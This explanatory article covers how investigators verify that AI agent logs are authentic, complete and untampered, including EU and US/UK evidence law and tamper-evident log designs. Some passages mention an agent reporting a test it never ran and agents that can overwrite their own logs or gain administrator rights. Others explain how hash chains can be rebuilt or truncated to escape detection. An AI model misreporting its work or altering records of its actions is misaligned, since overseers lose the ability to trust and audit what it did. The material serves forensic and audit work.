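# Forensic verification of AI system logs: how investigators establish whether recorded data has been tampered with or corrupted

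## AI system logs and what it means to verify them

Forensic verification of AI system logs means examining the records an AI system has left to establish what they can prove about its past behaviour. A log is a record of events that a system writes as it runs. Accident investigators, police, security teams and auditors depend on logs because they often have little other evidence. Nobody watched the system work, and questioning the model afterwards produces a new output, not a memory. Most of the methods come from digital forensics, cryptography and financial audit. AI agents are language models running inside software that lets them act, for example by sending email, running commands or moving files. Their logs are harder to verify because the agent under examination often writes the log itself or runs on the same machine as the software that writes it.

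*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching case about a single email. A firm runs an agent that is allowed to read, summarise and email the documents in one folder. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission from a separate authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. On 6 March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net. The agent's transcript, the log of its run, contains the email (labelled tx-23) and a confirmation from the chat interface under the account of a user named Alvarez. The mail gateway, the server that all the firm's external email must pass through, logged a delivery to that address, and the fingerprint it computed for the attachment matches the one in the transcript. The authorisation server's log contains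 no grant for the email.

The transcript contains a confirmation that a person approved the email, but the authorisation server's log contains no grant, and either record could be misleading. Someone could have added the confirmation to the transcript afterwards, or a person other than Alvarez could have clicked in the interface while Alvarez was away from an unlocked laptop. The authorisation server could also have issued a grant and then lost the entry. According to Zhao's analysis, a click in the agent's own interface is no substitute for a grant, so the email broke the policy, provided that the authorisation server's log is complete for the whole period in which a grant could have been recorded.

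### Who writes the records

The transcript is the fullest single record of an agent's run. It contains the agent's inputs, outputs, recorded reasoning and tool calls (requests that other software do something, such as send an email). The harness, the software that runs the agent and executes its tool calls, normally writes the transcript, rather than the agent writing it directly. Other records exist alongside the transcript, most of them for reasons unrelated to AI.

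| Record | What it holds | Who writes it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | Inputs, outputs, recorded reasoning, tool calls | The harness | The operator, an intruder, or the agent itself if its tools can reach the file |
| Tool-call log | Each request to a tool and the reply | The harness, or the service that receives the call | Whoever administers the machine that keeps it |
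| Operating-system log | Logins, programs started, sometimes files opened | The operating system | Anyone with administrator rights, including an agent that has gained them |
| Network and gateway logs | Connections, deliveries, blocked traffic | Firewalls, proxies, mail gateways | The team that runs those devices |
| Cloud provider logs | Requests to the provider, machines started, storage deleted | The cloud company | The company; the customer can often switch logging off or delete its own copies |
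| Sensor and video files | Measurements, images, sound | The camera, vehicle or recorder | Whoever holds the device or the exported file |

The last two columns matter more than the second. A detailed transcript from a harness that the agent could overwrite may be weaker evidence than one line in a gateway log. Zhao therefore asks anyone making a claim about an agent to name the writer of each record before looking at any of the records. In the email case, the operator supplies the transcript, the identity team exports the grants and the IT department exports the delivery log. Zhao's formal model treats the gateway and the authorisation server as outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it, since other teams run them. In a real investigation, somebody has to check that assumption, because all three teams work for the same firm and the records would not be independent if one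 administrator account had rights on all three machines.

Configuration files need separate treatment because they show only what an agent could do. The tool list for Zhao's agent lets it email any address on the internet, and its settings include an approval step. Both facts are useful, but only a record of the run can show what the agent did, including whether it sent any email.

### Authenticity, integrity, completeness and accuracy

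"Is this log genuine?" combines several questions. One is whether the log is authentic, meaning that it comes from its stated source and time. For the gateway's delivery log, an investigator would check whether the gateway produced the file or someone in IT assembled it by hand for the auditor.

Data has integrity if it has not changed since a particular moment, so investigators need to state which moment they mean. If they copy a disk on 10 March and can show that nothing on the copy has changed since, they have established integrity from 10 March onwards. This does not show whether the data changed in the four days between the email and the copy.

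A record is complete when it contains every event that should be in it. Financial auditors have long distinguished this "completeness" from "occurrence", which under their standards means that the recorded events happened. In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check and contains three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The fourth email does not prove that the agent did anything wrong, because it may have gone out by a path the harness does not log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

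Accuracy is a separate matter, because an authentic, unaltered and complete log can still record something false. The machine's clock may run ten minutes fast. A harness may log an email as sent when it has only handed it to a queue that later discards it. An agent may report a test it never ran, and the harness will store the false report unchanged. Cryptographic checks cannot detect these errors, because the entries were already false when they were written. Agreement between records written by different systems does provide evidence of accuracy. For an earlier email, tx-19, the authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, all with the same recipient and attachment. For that sequence to be false, someone would have needed control of all three systems, or the systems would have had to fail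 in matching ways.

Documents use the word "integrity" in different senses, which can confuse readers. The draft European standard on AI logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, adopts an older definition of integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Certifying a log's integrity in that sense is a much stronger claim than certifying that the file has not changed.

A log can be incomplete or inaccurate for several reasons, any of which can leave the same gap in the record. Tampering is deliberate alteration, deletion or fabrication by a person or an AI system. Corruption is accidental damage from hardware, software or transmission. Routine deletion removes old entries on a schedule set by a retention rule, which most logging systems use to save space. Some events never reach a log because nobody turned on that kind of logging or because the machine crashed before it wrote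 the entry to disk.

Zhao's email tx-31 is a case of this kind. The agent's entry for it records no grant, and the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao declines to call this a breach of policy because the grant may have existed even though it is missing from the surviving records. The loss of the log is a finding about the firm's record-keeping, separate from the verdict on the email. Sharif (2026) is less careful in *Agent Audit Trail*, which proposes a log format for agents under which checking software must flag a log as tampered whenever the fingerprints linking its entries fail to match. A failing disk can produce the same mismatch, so the check can show only that something changed, and establishing the cause requires separate evidence.

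### What checksums, hashes, MACs and signatures prove

Four tools turn up throughout this field, and they differ mainly in whom they protect against.

A checksum is a short value that software computes from data to catch accidental errors. The simplest kind adds up the digits. The label tx-23 gives 5, so if a fault changes it to tx-28, the sum becomes 10 and reveals the error. But a fault that swaps the digits to make tx-32 goes undetected because the sum is still 5. Better designs such as CRC-32, which network equipment and ZIP archives use, catch such swaps and miss only about one random error in four billion. None of them protects against deliberate tampering, because anyone who edits the data can compute a new checksum and store it with the data.

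A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of data for which finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns an input of practically any size into 256 bits, which people write as 64 characters. Suppose a system logs each approval decision as a line of one character, 1 for approved and 0 for refused. The SHA-256 hashes of the two possible lines are:

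```
1  6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
0  5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9
```

The two values agree in 4 of their 64 positions, about as many as two random strings would. An invisible line break at the end of either line would change its hash just as much. Sharif's format therefore puts every record into one standard layout before hashing it, so that a difference in spacing doesn't look like altered content.

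A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the file from which someone took the reference hash. It works against anybody who cannot replace that reference. If the hash sits next to the log on the same disk, an intruder can rewrite both; if an outside party wrote it down on the day, the intruder cannot. Hashes also let two systems show that they handled the same file, as the gateway and the agent did with the attachment to tx-23. They do not, however, let anyone read the content back. Sharif's format stores only a hash of the parameters of each tool call, to protect privacy, so an investigator with such a log would need the recipient's address and the rest of the parameters from some other source before the hash could confirm anything. (Very short content is an exception. With the one-character log above, anyone can hash both possibilities and see which one matches.)

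A message authentication code, or MAC, mixes a secret key into the fingerprint, so that only holders of the key can compute it or check it. The most common construction is HMAC:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here m is the log entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, K is the key padded to the length of the function's input block, a and b are fixed public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and ‖ joins them end to end. An intruder who edits the entry without knowing K cannot produce the matching code. But anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If the operator and the auditor share the key, a valid MAC assures the auditor that the entry came from one of them, but a court cannot use it to determine which one. A MAC also gives no protection against an intruder who finds the key on the machine that writes the log.

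A digital signature avoids the sharing problem by using a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In Sharif's format, which makes signatures optional, the software hashes the record and signs the hash with the agent's own private key. A valid signature proves that whoever controlled that key signed exactly those bytes. This is strong evidence that no outsider altered the file in transit, but it offers almost no protection against the operator or an agent that can call the signing function, because either can sign a false entry, or discard an entry and sign a replacement. A signature also does not establish when it was made unless someone other than the signer vouches for the time.

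Formats that store each entry's hash in the next entry have the same weakness if the log's owner can rebuild the whole series.

### What EU law requires systems to record

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety rules (Annex I).

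*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out the main duty, which is that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

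Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or copies kept outside the operator's control. Sharif's draft interprets the article's second paragraph as requiring systems to follow recognised standards, but the paragraph contains no such requirement. Zhao objects more broadly that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. An operator could comply by keeping a transcript that its own staff can edit, which would be of limited use in a dispute with that operator.

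Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets log retention rules for providers, the companies that put a system on the market. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, does the same for deployers, the organisations that use one. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An investigator therefore has reason to seek an explanation for a log missing after six weeks, while one missing after eight months may have been lawfully deleted as a matter of routine.

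As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them on the ground that the supporting standards and national authorities were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. A system already on the market before its date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Cars, aircraft and trains are largely exempt because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, the Act leaves AI requirements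 for those products to the legislation of each sector. An investigator in 2029 could well face a high-risk system that the Act never required to log anything.

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail, and Smith (2026) describes their roles in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, specifies common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logged events. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps the result to the Act. According to Zhao, in September 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was "Under Approval". CEN had sent the European draft out for comment on 28 May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. That could be faster than usual, because a draft that passes this comment stage can skip the formal vote, with the comments held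 over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

Companies have a practical reason to wait for it, because once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first AI Act standard cited there covers quality management.

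The draft of prEN 18229-1 is stricter than the Act in places. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take much longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. If the authorisation server had logged "no grant found for tx-23" as such an event, Zhao's auditor would have had an entry to verify instead of having to reason from an empty log.

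## Preserving the evidence and meeting the rules of court

Logs begin to disappear as soon as an incident is over, so investigators have to preserve them before they know which ones matter. Brandy Wityak, who handles complex incidents for the security firm LevelBlue, describes this problem in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. ("Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval.) LevelBlue has often asked a company for its logs and heard three days later that it can't find them, or that it never stored them though it thought it had. By then the firewall's records of connections to AI services are often gone too, and these may be the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when.

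### From the running machine to a working copy

Most logs have a size or age limit, and new entries replace old ones. A firewall that can hold 50 gigabytes of logs and writes 10 a day keeps five days of history. If someone responds to an incident by turning on more detailed logging and that doubles the volume, the firewall overwrites old entries twice as fast.

The first step is therefore to suspend deletion by switching off the clean-up jobs, raising the size limits and copying whatever is closest to expiring. In Zhao's email case, that means asking the operator for the transcript, the identity team for the authorisation server's log and the IT department for the gateway's log, all on the same day. Backups need the same protection, since most firms overwrite those on a schedule as well.

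Some evidence exists only in a machine's working memory and is lost when the power goes off. It includes running programs, open network connections and the keys to encrypted drives. On a machine that runs an agent, it can also include the conversation so far and log entries that the harness has not yet written to disk. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST also known as SP 800-86, puts network connections, login sessions and the contents of memory at the top of the collection list because they change soonest.

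Capturing memory also alters it, because the capture program loads into the same memory and overwrites some of its contents. Nobody can repeat the capture later, because the contents of memory keep changing. ISO/IEC 27037, the international guideline on collecting digital evidence, favours methods that another examiner can repeat. Where that is impossible, it relies on investigators to document what they did and be able to justify it.

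After copying the machine's memory, the investigator isolates it, normally by disconnecting the network and leaving the power on. There is a good argument for isolating the machine first when the agent itself is under suspicion, because an agent that can still run commands, or an intruder with remote access, could delete files while the investigator is copying memory. Cutting the connection and cancelling the agent's passwords and keys first will lose some live network data, but losing the transcript would usually be worse.

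Shutting an agent down normally can destroy evidence. Many agents run in a container, a disposable environment that the surrounding software deletes when the run ends, along with any files the agent left in it. Investigators can avoid this loss by pausing the virtual machine that hosts the container and saving its full state, including memory.

The investigator then makes a forensic image, a bit-for-bit copy of the storage device, including deleted and unused areas where the device will still return them. The investigator connects the device through a write blocker, which lets the computer read the drive but not write to it, because an ordinary computer starts changing a drive almost as soon as someone plugs it in. Even opening a drive in "read-only" mode can change it, because some file systems keep a journal of unfinished operations and complete them when the drive is opened. Portland State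 University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media* lists Linux settings that prevent this, but recommends a hardware blocker for work that may end up in court.

The imaging program hashes the data as it reads the drive and then hashes the finished image, and the two values should match. If the program cannot read damaged areas of the drive, it records their locations and fills the gaps with a fixed value. The investigator stores the original drive, records the hash where nobody with access to the image can edit it, and does all further work on a second copy. Anybody who later doubts a finding can hash the image again and repeat the analysis on the same data.

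Older tools often use the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash value under each function, so a person who prepared both files in advance could swap one for the other. Forging a match for a drive that somebody else has already imaged is much harder, so the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that writes guidance for forensic laboratories, has accepted both functions for checking images. Using SHA-256 takes almost no extra effort, and the examiner then doesn't have to defend the choice of an older function.

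The chain of custody is the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did to it. It connects the hash to a physical object. Without it, a matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that either came from the agent's server. The samsclass.info course slides *Disk Imaging* call for both parties to sign at every transfer. They also list what to store with the image: the imaging tool's name and version, the exact command, the hash values and the times. Investigators also record the write blocker's serial number.

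An image made on 10 March can't rule out changes made in the four days since the email, but an older copy can narrow that period. Suppose the firm's backup system copied the transcript on the night of 6 March, a few hours after the email, and that copy matches the one in the image. In that case, anyone who altered the transcript either did so before the backup ran that night or also had access to the backups. Investigators should look for such copies before they begin their analysis.

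### Flash drives and cloud services

The procedure above was developed for magnetic hard drives, where data stays unchanged until something writes to it. Solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory, reorganise and erase data on their own. When a user deletes a file, the operating system normally sends the drive a TRIM command listing the blocks no longer in use, and the drive erases them in the background to make room for new data. A write blocker cannot prevent this, because the drive's own controller does the erasing whenever the drive has power.

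As a result, investigators can often recover deleted log entries from a magnetic drive but seldom from a modern solid-state one. Two accurate images of the same solid-state drive, made an hour apart, can also have different hashes, which an opposing lawyer may present as evidence of tampering. The examiner can respond by hashing the individual files as well. If the transcript and the other existing files match in both images and only unused space differs, the likely explanation is the drive's own clearing of deleted data. It also helps to make the image early and treat its hash as the reference, since later images may never have the same hash.

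Drive encryption gives investigators a reason to copy a machine while it is running and the drive is unlocked. According to the samsclass.info slides, this is already the standard method in incident response because it is faster and easier. However, a live copy of the active files leaves out deleted material, and files that change during copying may be recorded in a state that never existed at any single moment.

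In a cloud service, there may be no drive to seize. The customer rents a virtual machine whose data is stored on hardware shared with other customers, and can usually save a snapshot of its virtual disk. Only the provider holds other records, such as its internal access logs, and an investigator has to request them or obtain a court order. The investigator also depends on the provider's account of how it collected and stored the data before it was exported.

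Limited retention periods put investigators under time pressure. Amazon's CloudTrail service, for example, shows customers the last 90 days of account activity unless they have arranged for longer storage, and by default it leaves out many events, including the reading of individual stored files. Records requested in the fourth month may be unavailable even though nobody improperly deleted them. Investigators may also want to ask whether a second copy exists outside the provider's control. Crash lawyers, for instance, secure the memory card inside a Tesla's computer, a step that Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) recommends.

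### What to keep from the AI system itself

A perfect image of the agent's server may not contain the model, which often runs on another company's machines. The firm may also have changed the agent's instructions since the incident. Investigators therefore need to preserve the following items separately, each in the version in use at the time.

| Item | What to preserve | What commonly goes wrong |
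|---|---|---|
| Model weights and version | The files of learned numbers that make up the model, with their hash; for a hosted model, the exact version name and a written request that the provider keep it | A general name such as "latest" points to a different model a month later |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions that the harness sent to the model with each conversation | Staff improve the instructions after the incident and keep only the new text |
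| Tool definitions | The name, description and permitted inputs of every tool | A restriction added on 7 March makes the agent look more constrained than it was on 6 March |
| Sampling settings | The values that control how randomly the model picks its words, any random seed, and length limits | The harness relied on the provider's defaults, which later changed |
| Harness version | The program code, its configuration and the software libraries it used | An automatic update replaces the version that wrote the log |
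| Other inputs | Documents the agent retrieved, its saved notes, and each request exactly as the harness sent it | The harness shortened a long conversation before sending it, so the transcript differs from what the model received |

Investigators need a model's weights to rerun it on its logged inputs. Providers will rarely hand over the weights of a commercial model, and may retire it within a year or two. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to keep the files and give their hash to the court or another outside party. If a judge later orders access, investigators can use the hash to check whether the provider has produced the same files, but not whether those were the files the agent was using on the day in question.

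The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. A transcript may show all of a six-hour run even though the model had only a summary of the first five hours when it sent the disputed email. An investigator who blames the agent for ignoring an instruction needs to know whether that instruction was still in the model's input at the time.

### Logs in American courts

American federal courts treat the authenticity of a log and the reliability of its contents as separate matters. To establish authenticity under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a log needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. One way to do this for computer output, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system that produced the output and show that it gives an accurate result.

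Authenticating electronic evidence used to mean bringing a technician to court, often to confirm facts that nobody disputed. Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been enough in many cases, if the other side has notice and a chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. In the email case, someone from the IT department could certify the gateway's delivery log under this rule. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. In practice, an examiner certifies that the image and the original drive gave the same hash value.

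A certificate under Rule 902(14) shows only that the copy is accurate, so a forged log on an accurately copied disk would satisfy the rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, pointed out in its May report that a certificate under Rule 902(13) does not settle whether the output is reliable. The opponent can still argue that the system records events wrongly.

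Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses logs or other electronic information that it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data, nobody can restore or replace it from another source, and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. Severe penalties, such as instructing the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

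How Rule 37(e) applies to Zhao's email tx-31 depends on the facts. The firm lost an hour of the authorisation server's log while moving its storage. If nobody expected a lawsuit at the time, the rule does not apply. If the firm had already received a legal complaint about the agent's emails, a judge would want to know why it moved the data without a backup, and whether the gateway or an old snapshot could supply the missing records. The judge would still need evidence of intent, such as a message telling staff not to keep the old storage, before presuming that the log would have hurt the firm.

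### Proposed rules for AI evidence

The Advisory Committee has spent three years examining whether the existing rules are adequate for AI. Under Rule 702, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool has to show that the method is reliable. The problem arises when a party offers the tool's output without an expert, for example through an operator who ran a face-recognition system without knowing how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 standards to such output if it would count as expert testimony when given by a person.

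The version of the rule the judiciary published in August 2025 was probably too broad, because it covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected that the rule could impose heavier requirements on location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Other critics feared that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 was sufficient and that the proposal addressed a future problem.

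In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft. It now covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note lists factors for the judge to consider, including which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Output from a system that discards its logs would therefore be harder to get admitted.

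Most logs would fall outside draft Rule 707, since a gateway's record of a delivery is not an opinion. But suppose the firm ran an AI tool on the agent's transcript and the tool flagged it as edited. If the firm offered that result without a forensic examiner, the rule would probably apply. It might also apply if a party relied on the agent's explanation of a server failure, as recorded in the transcript, to prove the cause. It would probably not apply if the party offered the explanation only to show what the agent wrote.

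Scholars disagree about the remedy. *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarises an article by Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks the existing rules mostly work but sees a gap when non-experts testify about AI output. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin's title suggests that the solution is the hearsay rule, which restricts reports of what somebody said outside court. The committee considers that rule a poor fit because it relies on cross-examining the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

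A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with material fabricated by generative AI. A party alleging fabrication would first have to produce evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The definition includes text, so the rule could cover a transcript invented by a language model, but a log altered by hand would stay under the ordinary rule. This is an odd result for log evidence, since many forgeries require only a text editor.

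Under either rule, a general warning that logs are easy to fake is unlikely to persuade a court. The committee cites a 2019 appeal, *United States v. Peterson*, in which the court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how to fake a text message because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. A lawyer challenging an agent's transcript should look for specific evidence of a problem, such as a gateway entry that contradicts the transcript.

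Neither draft is close to becoming law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October 2026, and they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, which weakens the case for urgency. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

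### The Horizon case and the presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) put this presumption up for review. In the Post Office prosecutions, defendants who had no means of finding such evidence were wrongly convicted.

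The Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches around 2000. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. When a count found less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible for the difference, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. The Post Office therefore needed the log to prove both that money was missing and that the subpostmaster had made the entries under their user name.

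According to Mayer Brown (2025), an international law firm, more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. The rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. This was a strong reason to test the new system before trusting it in court, although the rise alone does not prove a fault, because the system might have exposed thefts that the old paperwork missed.

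In December 2019 the High Court, deciding a claim by more than 500 subpostmasters, found that Horizon contained many errors that could create false shortfalls. In one fault, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, a screen failed to close after the user had recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each press of the Enter key then recorded the delivery again. After four entries Horizon had recorded £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short although nobody had taken any money.

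Hashing the branch's records would not have exposed this error, because the entries were false from the start, but comparing them with an independent record, such as the dispatch note for a single delivery of £8,000, would have. The court also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into branch accounts remotely, in some cases so that they appeared to come from the subpostmaster. The user name on an entry therefore did not establish who had made it. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible.

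Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti described these tests in the House of Lords on 11 February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office was among those who wanted the section repealed, because prosecutions might fail on its technical requirements. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997 and Parliament legislated for it in 1999, after which the presumption applied instead.

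Restoring section 69 might achieve less than campaigners hope. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working normally was enough to satisfy the section. A Post Office manager could in good faith have said much the same about Horizon. The requirement would have helped only if judges had insisted on seeing error reports, records of known faults and logs of remote access. However, civil courts lost their equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and, by Mayer Brown's account, never replaced it with a presumption. It is hard to see why a criminal defendant should start from a weaker position than a party to a commercial dispute.

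Reform has moved slowly. The government asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, then withdrew the amendment, hoping the government would offer an alternative. By the Lords debate on 10 March, discussion had turned to changing the rules of court procedure. One peer complained that the plan left the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix", according to Parallel Parliament's record. Kidron acknowledged the minister's worry about how many computers now produce evidence; a full reliability hearing for every phone record would be unworkable.

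The bill became law on 8 May 2026 as the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026). Lawyers whose case depends on software should also check the current Criminal Procedure Rules, which the responsible committee amended in June, because any changes of the kind peers discussed would appear there.

The Post Office has been opposing the first appeal over Capture, a floppy-disk accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. A 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture was also likely to be faulty, and in October 2026 the government announced an investigation into the software used before Horizon (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*).

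Kidron also asked how someone prosecuted because of a computer error could prove the error without access to the system. A right to challenge the evidence does not by itself provide that access. A subpostmaster could see a shortfall on the screen, but Fujitsu held the error reports. A defendant facing an agent's transcript would similarly need the harness, the system prompt and the provider's logs, and the companies whose system was in question would hold most of these.

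## Logs built to reveal later changes

To close the four-day gap between the email and the forensic image, logging software has to protect each entry as it writes it. A person or agent that controls the machine can still edit or delete entries, but the software can make those changes detectable, so engineers call these logs tamper-evident. The simplest design is easy to defeat, and most later designs fix a specific weakness in it.

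### Hash chains

A hash chain gives every entry a hash that covers both the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. Instead of using SHA-256, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits, starting from a hash of 50. In this example, an agent logs how many files it attached to each of four emails.

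| Entry | Files attached | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 × 50 + 3 = 353 | 53 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 × 53 + 8 = 379 | 79 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 × 79 + 2 = 555 | 55 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 × 55 + 5 = 390 | 90 |

Suppose a forger later changes entry 2 from 8 files to 1. An investigator who recomputes the chain gets 53 for entry 1, which matches. The calculation for entry 2 is now 7 × 53 + 1 = 372, which gives 72, but the log contains 79, so the check fails. If the forger also replaced 79 with 72, the check fails at entry 3 instead, where the investigator gets 06 and the log contains 55. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry, until the forger replaces the last hash, 90, with 47 and the whole chain passes.

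Even with a real hash function, anyone who can write to the whole file can alter an entry and rebuild the file from that point onwards, because the rule for computing the hashes is public and involves no secret. Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing one record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, rebuilding a million records would take less than two minutes.

Cutting off the end of the log, called truncation, takes even less work. If somebody deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two, with hashes 53 and 79, still form a valid chain, so no calculation on them can reveal the deletion.

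Both forgeries fail if somebody outside the owner's control wrote down at the time that the log had four entries and ended in 90. A note of this kind is a checkpoint. The rewritten log ends in 47, and the truncated one is two entries short. (With two-digit hashes, a forger could easily find other numbers that also end in 90. With SHA-256 that is infeasible.)

Sharif's format for agent logs differs slightly in that each record contains the hash of the previous record but not its own. An edit to record 2 therefore produces a mismatch at record 3, and nothing in the chain protects the last record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this type of chain by editing a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain revealed every edit except the one in the final entry, and deletions gave the same result. The test edits left the later hashes unchanged, but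 an intruder who recomputed them would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

To protect the end of a session, Sharif's format adds a closing record with a "session hash" computed from all the links, and Sharif recommends storing that value somewhere else. The closing record is optional because an agent that crashes cannot write one, so somebody who cuts off the end of a log can make the session look like a crash.

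### Keys that the machine erases

A message authentication code stops an intruder from recomputing a log only until the intruder takes over the machine that holds the key. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect everything the machine had logged before the break-in. The machine uses a new key for every entry and destroys the old one:

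tag_i = MAC(K_i, e_i)

K_{i+1} = H(K_i), after which the machine erases K_i

An auditor chooses K_1, installs it on the machine and keeps a copy elsewhere. If an intruder, or an agent that has gained administrator rights, takes over after entry 1,000, the machine's memory holds K_1001. The intruder can compute every later key from it, but recovering K_1000 or any earlier key would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. An intruder who rewrites entry 600 therefore cannot make a valid tag for it, and the auditor, who can compute K_600 from K_1, will find the mismatch. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity.

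Investigators particularly want the entries that record the break-in, and the machine writes these just before the intruder gains control of the log. Many loggers hold new entries in a queue before processing them, so a fast intruder can edit the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have demonstrated this attack. The paper's own system, Nitro, computes each tag inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, as the event occurs.

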